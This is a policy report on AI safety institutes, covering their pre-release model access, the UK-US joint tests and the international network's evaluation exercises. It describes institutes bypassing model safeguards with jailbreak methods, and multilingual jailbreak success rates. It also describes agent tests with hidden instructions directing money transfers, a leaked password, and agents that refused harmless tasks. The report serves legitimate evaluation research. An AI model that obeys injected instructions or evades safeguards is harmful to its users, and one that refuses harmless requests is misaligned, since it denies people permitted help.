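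On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator with power to penalise companies, as Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, publish their safety plans, report incidents quickly and let independent experts evaluate their models. The institute would supply the technical expertise and the regulator would enforce the rules. The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027. The announcement did not specify which models the rules would cover, how large the penalties would be or when they would start.

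This plan is close to what the British parliamentary committee proposed the same month, and it has the same weakness. It does not yet limit how the government may use what companies disclose in incident reports, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). But an official review of the Medicare incident recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and the government accepted this. If the bill leaves out such protections, developers and foreign partners may share less with the institute.

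### Who has tested a model before release

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of the seven institutes has tested a frontier model before its release. The evidence is strongest for Japan. When Anthropic announced its memorandum with Australia in 2026, it said that its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes involved "early access" and sharing technical information. This suggests that Japan's institute can get models before release through a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic did not say which models the institute had received or whether it had finished testing any of them before release.

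In Australia, Anthropic's announcement went further than the signed memorandum. The company said it would share findings on new capabilities with the Australian institute and take part in joint evaluations. The memorandum, published by the Australian Government (2026), provides only for "technical exchanges and collaborations". It does not mention access before release and is not intended to have legal effect.

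Charlton said that Australia's AI Safety Institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month, but did not say that the models were unreleased. The institute's *About us* page names CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, as technical partners. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), the directorate has access to frontier models but depends on its connection with the United States for that access. Canada, which also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, could in principle get access in a similar way, but the other five countries are not members.

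A parliamentary committee wants the directorate's access to models to depend less on companies' goodwill. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, it proposes that companies wishing to train frontier models in Australia should have to give the directorate early access to new ones. This would use Australia's land, energy and data centres as bargaining power, but it would not cover models trained elsewhere, which currently include nearly all of the most advanced ones.

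A good relationship with a developer may not secure access to its models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told the UK institute in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. That meant none of the seven institutes had it, whatever agreements they had signed.

### Whether small institutes duplicate the work of large ones

The argument against building many institutes is strongest for tests of general abilities. A model that can break into a simulated company network in London can do the same in Ottawa. The tests need scarce specialists and secure computers, and every additional institute with access adds to the risk of a leak. Developers would also have to answer similar questions from a dozen governments in the weeks before a release. Funding one or two strong teams and sharing their conclusions would make more sense for these tests.

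Supporters of larger budgets reply that more funding helps an institute get access to models. An Australian MP argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the UK institute had received early access because it had 16 times as much funding, and that Australia had no chance to test Mythos. A skilled team does give companies more reason to cooperate. But the UK institute also had agreements dating from 2023 and close ties with Washington, and in autumn 2026 it lost access to some new models despite its budget. A tenfold increase in Australia's spending might improve its tests without giving it access to unreleased models.

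The case for local institutes is stronger for safety questions whose answers depend on the country. Developers do much of their safety training in English, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Hindi. A speaker of the language can also recognise a dangerous answer that an automatic translation would hide. The Network's joint tests have therefore included comparisons between languages. Local staff also know which public systems an agent might attack, how a fraudster would address an elderly customer and which national laws apply. Foreign partners cannot easily buy this knowledge, so it is probably the best thing a small institute can offer them.

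Institutes in different countries can also check each other's findings. A second team that repeats a British test can catch a mistake in the setup, and a finding from several countries is harder to dismiss as the view of one government. Such checks could become more valuable as the White House takes more control of the US institute. But if every institute runs the same tests in the UK institute's Inspect software, a flaw in a test may affect all their results. To catch such flaws, some institutes would have to design their own tests, which costs more. They need no one's permission to do this on open-weight models, which are only months behind the leading models.

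An institute also has domestic work that no foreign body can take over. Medicines regulators and consumer agencies need someone to explain what a British or American test result means for the products they oversee, and a government negotiating with OpenAI needs advisers who can tell whether an explanation is plausible. Australia planned much of its institute around this work, which requires fewer people than a full testing programme, but they must be good enough to question the results they receive. With six evaluators, South Korea would do better to choose a few subjects, such as Korean-language safeguards, than to copy the whole British programme.

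This division of labour leaves the smaller countries dependent on partners who may stop sharing. That risk is a reason for each of them to keep some general testing ability, even if it duplicates their partners' work while sharing continues.

Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later institutes might pay more attention to innovation and the benefits of AI, which could appeal to developing countries. They gave the example of India, where discussions of AI covered health, education and farming as well as safety. India's institute, with its university partners and Indian datasets, fits that description fairly well. Its work on the country's many languages could be useful to the Network, but India is not a member and has to arrange any exchange with the members separately.

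## The joint testing partnership between the British and American institutes

The British and American institutes probably have the closest working relationship of any two institutes. Their partnership is based on a memorandum of understanding that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024, when both institutes were five months old. By the end of that year, the institutes had published joint tests of two models.

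### The memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed the memorandum. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The full text does not appear to be public, but a short UK government note, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), "summarises key elements" of it. Donelan's 16 April written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), lists the same activities.

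The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, covering methods, infrastructure and procedures. They also intended to do research together, "explore" exchanges of staff and carry out at least one joint test. The note contains no budget or deadlines. They planned to run the joint test on a "publicly accessible model", so they could have done it without a developer's help.

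The institutes also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only in accordance with national laws and "contracts". The contract condition gives developers a good deal of control, since a developer's agreement with one institute can forbid it from passing results to the other. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described a more ambitious deal in which the institutes would also "share model access". The government's note does not mention this, and there is no public sign that either institute has given the other a model that only it had received.

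At first, only the British institute had models to test before release. When it tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it shared the results with the American institute. On 29 August, the US institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these provided for access to major new models before and after release, and the US institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British. Within eight weeks, Anthropic released the first model that both institutes had tested in advance.

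### The two tests of late 2024

That model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The November technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, covers the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. The second joint report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers OpenAI's o1, which came out in December. It leaves out safeguards, and the version tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

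The institutes followed the same procedure both times. Staff first ran the model on practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the setup that might hold it back. They corrected these faults and then ran the full set of tasks. In agent tasks, the model proposed one command at a time. The testing software ran each command in a sandbox and returned the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. On the hacking challenges, each model had ten attempts, and one success was enough to pass.

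The early version of o1 often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. Both institutes adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, then repeated all the tests.

The table shows the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. In the first test, the comparison models were the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though some parts of it left one out. The second test added the upgraded Sonnet.

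| Area | Institute and test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK: public and private challenges | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK: public and private challenges | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| AI development | US: nine public tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
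| Software engineering | UK: its own tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK: its own tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The o1 report gives inconsistent figures for the apprentice-level score, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. In the American AI development tasks, the model had to improve another machine-learning model. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

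Only the US institute published results on biology. It tested the models on more than 1,100 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from a public benchmark, whose creators had also tested PhD-level experts. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. With software tools, it slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences. o1 came close to matching the experts on sequences. When the US institute removed the answer options from some questions, scores generally fell, so the multiple-choice format had probably made the models look more knowledgeable than they were.

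NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the US institute bypassed the model's safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public. The UK institute, which also used methods of its own, could bypass them routinely. Both institutes considered this consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

The scores are now out of date. In 2024 the upgraded Sonnet failed all eight of the British institute's attack-planning and execution tasks that required at least apprentice-level skill. By July 2026 the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network.

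### How much the scores could show

Both reports refer to a "limited period" of access without giving the number of days. The institutes warned that ordinary users, with more time, would probably get better performance from the models. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which could make the models look weaker than they were. The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Both reports include a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release.

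The small number of tasks was another problem. The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, first as the model under test and then as a comparison. Its apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second. Between the reports, the UK institute changed a prompt, and the second report includes 13 tasks at that level instead of 14. The ten-point rise is larger than the upgraded model's seven-point lead over the older Sonnet in the first report, so a slightly different setup could have produced that lead even without any progress between the models.

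### What "joint" meant in practice

The two institutes ran different tests of Sonnet, which NIST called "separate but complementary". The trade publication MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks. That scepticism is fair for the tests themselves, since the institutes cooperated mainly on the work around them. They used the same basic agent design, largely the same comparison models and the same way of presenting uncertainty. They also discussed each other's methods, helped interpret the findings and published the results together.

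The US institute also adapted its hacking and AI development benchmarks to run in Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. It matched its hacking challenges to the British classification of skills, which made it easier for one team to understand what the other had measured.

Using different tasks had an advantage. In the American hacking test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. In the British test, it scored slightly below the upgraded Sonnet, though the difference was within the margin of error. A government that saw only the American result might have concluded that o1 was clearly better at hacking, when its advantage may have been limited to certain kinds of problem.

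A model may have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training, and the British tasks also helped check for this. The UK institute had 15 public hacking challenges and 32 private ones. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on the private ones, as it would if it had memorised some public answers. There were too few tasks to be sure, but the comparison gave some assurance that memorisation did not explain the overall result. The American hacking test used only public challenges, so it could not provide this check.

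Neither institute repeated the other's work, so the tests could not show whether a second laboratory would get the same score. With limited time, it made sense to run a wider range of tests instead. But given how much the upgraded Sonnet's score changed between the reports, it would probably have been worth having both institutes run a small set of the same tasks.

Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release. The reports do not describe what the companies changed in response. It is also unclear how much of each other's work the institutes could see. They must have seen enough to discuss methods and results, but their descriptions of the method do not specify whether the US institute had access to the UK institute's private challenges or to complete records of its runs. The UK institute withheld its biology findings from both public reports, though it may have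 shared them with the US institute in confidence.

In the o1 tests, experts from CISA and the NSA read records of the models' attempts at the American hacking challenges and commented on how realistic the tasks were. The US institute was therefore drawing on the security agencies in 2024, well before President Trump gave them the leading role.

### Security testing in 2025

In 2025 the institutes moved from single tests towards continuous work on safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how each institute, under its own agreement with the company, tested several versions of the system that detects attempts to get around Claude's protections. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked. At critical times the company was in daily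 contact with the institutes.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows the division of labour more clearly. The US institute examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The institute found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK institute focused on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, its staff met OpenAI's about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

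NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the American research as "completed in partnership with" the UK institute. But OpenAI describes two programmes with little overlap, so the partnership may have been mostly coordination. Coordination is still useful because it saves a developer from answering the same questions twice and lets each institute work on what it does best.

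The public learned less about this work than about the 2024 tests. The earlier reports described individual tasks and gave scores for each model. In 2025 the institutes published short announcements, and readers had to go to the companies' own posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers them to those posts. The UK institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger also appears in OpenAI's account. This gave the companies more control over how the public saw the results.

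### The technology agreement of September 2025

The two governments signed a broader agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, has one item on the institutes. They are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by working on measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff.

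According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the agreement "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The new focus shows in the item on the institutes, which does not mention safety, a word both institutes had dropped from their names earlier that year. The item also does not promise joint tests or the sharing of information about particular models. But the deal leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum could continue.

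Like the memorandum, the agreement creates no legal obligations, and it commits neither side to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. The agreement becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so a dispute about tariffs or food could delay the planned cooperation on AI testing. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum includes no such condition.

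Within three months, in December 2025, the United States suspended the agreement, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, demanded "substantial progress" in the trade talks before it could resume, as AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal* reported. American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The British government said it wanted to resume talks promptly.

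### A shared result in 2026

The technical partnership continued after the suspension. On 23 July 2026 the institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results under both names and does not indicate which institute ran which test. This was much closer to a single joint test than the institutes' work in 2024. It also fits the original promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model better than the two pre-release tests did.

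Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area. It reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes called the results preliminary. The model's hosting limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

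Testing a Chinese model suited both sides. The US institute's mandate includes assessing rival countries' systems, and the UK institute wants to know how quickly open-weight models are catching up. American models were politically more difficult. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its release.

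### Why the exchange worked and what others could copy

The partnership probably depended most on each institute having its own agreement with each developer. Both could test the same unreleased model without one sending it to the other. They could limit their exchange to methods and findings, and a company that already trusted both institutes had less reason to object to their sharing these. With the companies' consent, the institutes also needed no information gateway.

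The two countries' long practice in sharing secrets probably helped too, though the evidence is indirect. The 2025 agreement calls them "most trusted security and defense partners". Anthropic valued the governments' expertise in intelligence analysis as well as cybersecurity, and OpenAI wrote of working with "allied governments". Security clearances and secure communications would make it easier for staff to discuss a serious weakness in a model. But many of the 2024 tests used public benchmarks, and two institutes without this history could have done much of the same work if the developers had agreed.

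The technical methods are the easiest part of the partnership for other institutes to copy. The American benchmarks of 2024 were public. Two institutes with a similar memorandum could agree on a common agent design and start with open-weight models. They could improve on the 2024 tests by having both teams run some of the same tasks.

Access to unreleased models is much harder to reproduce. Every institute would need its own agreement with each company, and of the smaller institutes, only Japan's seems to have come close. The 2025 work also took a lot of the developers' time. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers and met them nearly every week for months, and it could hardly do the same for a dozen governments. A company could instead allow one institute to share certain results with named partners. This would require only a contract clause, but the partners would have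 to rely on that institute's testing.

Countries take longer to build trust in each other's handling of secrets than to develop a testing method. Canada and Australia already have that trust with both Britain and the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, so they are the most likely to reproduce this part of the partnership. Singapore and India would have to build it another way, probably by first sharing less sensitive results.

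## The joint testing exercises of the international network

The Network extends technical cooperation from two institutes to ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Few of the ten can test unreleased models as the British and American institutes did in 2024, so the Network has focused on comparing test methods. Its members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and published their first common guidance in July 2026.

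### A forum without binding duties

The Network is based on a short mission statement that its members issued in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The statement set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members planned to study the risks and abilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. They would work towards common testing practices, possibly through joint exercises, and look for shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. Inclusion meant sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

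None of this is binding. The members "plan" and "intend" to do these things, often only "where appropriate", and the statement contains no budget, voting rules or duty to take part, so a member can skip an exercise. The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot but is not listed as a participant in the full report on either 2025 exercise, though it contributed some analysis and software.

Members also do not need a fully staffed institute to take part. Australia joined both 2025 exercises before it had announced its own institute. It relied on researchers from five outside organisations, including the national science agency's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

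Each exercise had its own lead institutes, usually including those of Singapore and the UK. In December 2025 the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. In 2026 the coordinator's work was mostly turning the members' discussions into written guidance.

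### The pilot and a six-point gap

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks to find out what happens when different laboratories run the same test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but this hardly mattered for that purpose. The institutes' experts met weekly, recorded their settings and used two software packages, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

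| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), first score | School mathematics, final score | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The mathematics test shows that two teams can get different results from the same model. All three teams gave the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart.

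To find the cause, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two details of the setup. One was the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words). If the limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it reaches its result. The other was how the software extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning. If it looks in the wrong place or for the wrong format, it can mark a correct answer as wrong. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score.

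The model's score had risen by more than six points, although its mathematical ability had not changed. An error that large could hide or reverse some of the differences between models that the British and American institutes reported that year. The final British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than the stated margins of error would suggest. The British team apparently used different solved examples, which may explain the remaining difference.

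The reading test includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model will invent an answer. The institutes reported an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer it includes) in the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here, the scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two used simple instructions without step-by-step reasoning. The American score was closer to the model's best performance, though no team had made a mistake. The institutes then reported a range of results for different prompting methods and documented the choices behind them.

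For the remaining benchmark, the American institute tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the examples of step-by-step reasoning were in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers.

### The multilingual test of 2025

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts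 to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages had only part of the set.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Another language model, the "judge", labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Reviewers at the participating institutes then checked the labels in the languages they knew, and their verdict took precedence.

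Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the gap was largest for jailbreaking. In Japan's run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

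The judge was less reliable than its overall agreement with people suggested. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The Japanese institute broke down the results in more detail for 800 answers about crime, privacy and intellectual property. Judge and reviewers agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in about 93% of cases, but most answers were harmless and easy to approve. Of the 111 answers the reviewers found unacceptable, the judge flagged only 52. It never rejected an answer they had accepted, so all its mistakes on this set made the models look safer.

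Many of the judge's mistakes involved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In a French test, a model was told to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that the password was not "Delta012". The judge detected the refusal but not that the answer had leaked the password.

The human reviewers had problems too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them. Translation was another difficulty. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, although that copyright had already expired under Canadian law.

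A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that the UK institute ran the public benchmark Cybench, which has 40 tasks, and a much larger internal benchmark from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on the prompts before they started, which saved time when they compared results.

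### The agent test of July 2025

The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fraud and leakage part had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. These were the languages of the multilingual test, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay removed. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks. The agents could not harm anyone because the tools were simulated.

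Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that were vague or carried a risk the user had overlooked. In one, the user asked the agent to post a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

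Singapore ran two models as agents. Model A, the larger one, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%. The best result in any language, 57%, was still below the weakest category in the multilingual test, although the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. An agent could fail by acting unsafely, but also by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, and the overall pass rate does not separate these failures. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the low scores do not reflect unsafe behavior alone.

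Two judge models and human reviewers graded the full record of each agent's actions. The organisers corrected a weakness of the previous exercise by keeping the judges' verdicts separate from the reviewers' main worksheet. The judge models did worse than before. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with the reviewers of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. In one case the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

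Translation was harder than it would be for a chatbot because the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' program code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail and the agent would appear incapable. The institutes checked the translations by hand but could not test every tool, so some of the differences in results between languages probably come from the translations.

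For the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began with the same settings and ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although one model had often reached the lower limit.

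Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. The full report by Seah and colleagues identifies the affected model as Model E, whereas the UK institute's summary names Model F. The full report is probably right, since it attributes the lack of effect on Model F to other settings that restricted how random its output could become. An evaluator who copied a temperature from another model's test could therefore get a misleadingly low score.

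Across repeated attempts at the 79 InterCode tasks, Model F had mixed success on 45 tasks and Model E on 39. A single attempt could easily have given the wrong impression of what either model could do. The main results on fraud and leaks came from one run per language, so small differences between languages in those results mean little.

### From safety to measurement

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and took "safety" out of the Network's name. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also came after the British and American institutes were both renamed. In May 2026, NIST dropped the word from the name of its AI research consortium too, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

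NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a more political account of American aims. It says that CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values", counter authoritarian influence and advocate for US interests.

The new name describes the exercises quite accurately, since the members had always put methods ahead of results. But the stated purpose also changed. In 2024 it was to help governments understand the risks of AI and minimise harm. The British announcement of 2025 is mostly about trust, which it presents as necessary for the adoption of AI. A measurement body can serve either purpose, but the choice affects which tests it develops first.

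In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- choose settings that suit this purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work;
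- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- state how uncertain the results are and make tests realistic;
- take account of different languages and cultures;
- explain the main findings in terms that policymakers can understand.

Most of these practices would be uncontroversial in any laboratory, and a government could accept them without changing much. Still, the institutes had learned from experience why some were necessary. They had needed transcripts to explain Singapore's mathematics score, and native speakers had found errors that automated grading missed.

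Members and companies had not settled whether every test should start from an account of how a model could cause harm, or what to do first when time and money are short. They also had not decided how much evaluators should publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test complete AI systems rather than the models inside them.

Several members have since proposed answers. The French institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform and starting with quick tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests of a system should reflect its actual purpose and users. Canada favours open publication, except for material that would help attackers or that developers could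 use to train models for the test.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network, whose new title is abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automated grading, and it builds on the American institute's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2.

If evaluators adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model and then use the same questions for the final score, the score may only show that the prompts suit those questions. NAAIMES advises dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These proportions are a rule of thumb. The division would not have removed the gap in the 2024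 reading test, but it would have made it easier to tell how much of the American lead would carry over to new questions.

NAAIMES also recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It sets no maximum rate of disagreement, so two evaluators could follow the advice and still accept graders with very different rates. The Japanese results suggest that evaluators should report how many unacceptable answers a grader misses, as well as how often it agrees with people.

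Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code and the company that hosts the model. The host matters because the same model can perform differently on different services, for instance if one compresses it to save computing power. With these records, another laboratory could look for the cause of a strange score, as the three institutes did in 2024.

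The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists red-teaming, agent tests and human uplift studies among the subjects it does not cover. These three are among the main methods of pre-deployment testing. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, although the 2024 mission statement gave this as an example of the guidance members hoped to develop. The Network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next documents.

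### A possible route to international standards

Standards bodies could turn such guidance into formal standards, which are usually voluntary but become binding when a law refers to them. The most active international body for AI is a joint committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three ways for institutes to take part in writing standards.

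| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Technical expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

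A small group of allies could move quickly, but other countries might reject standards they had no part in writing. The ISO/IEC committee had 39 participating countries in 2024, but ISO and IEC work slowly and typically revise a standard only every five years. Fort suggests that the institutes write a standard among themselves and then submit it to the committee, though most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff.

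The Network's guidance resembles the beginning of that process, but it is not yet a standard, and there is no public sign that anyone has submitted it to ISO or the IEC.

The most direct route to ISO may be through the United States. In May 2026 NIST described a group in its consortium that writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for AI testing that it will submit to private standards bodies. Since the Network built on NIST's guide, recommendations like the Network's could reach ISO this way. But the drafts come from an American consortium, so the other nine members would have to influence them through NIST or their own national standards bodies.

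The guidance could also gain influence in Europe without becoming a standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure, and the Network's methods could help a developer show that its evaluations meet these requirements. The AI Office belongs to the Network and enforces the AI Act, so it would probably recognise these methods.

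Wider participation would make any of these routes more legitimate. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations from the AI summits. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the Network to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what evaluators measure.

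### Public models and sensitive risks

The exercises can be criticized for avoiding the hardest and most important cases. None tested whether a model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. The first two used models that were already public, and Seah and colleagues do not describe any model in the third as unreleased. A government judging a new model before its release would have learned little about it from the Network.

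The pilot suggests that institutes need shared methods before they can trust each other's results on sensitive matters. Three capable teams got scores more than six points apart on school mathematics and found the cause only by exchanging code and logs. If this had happened with a secret biology test and an unreleased model, the developer or a security agency might have blocked that exchange. By using public models, the institutes could find such faults while the consequences were small.

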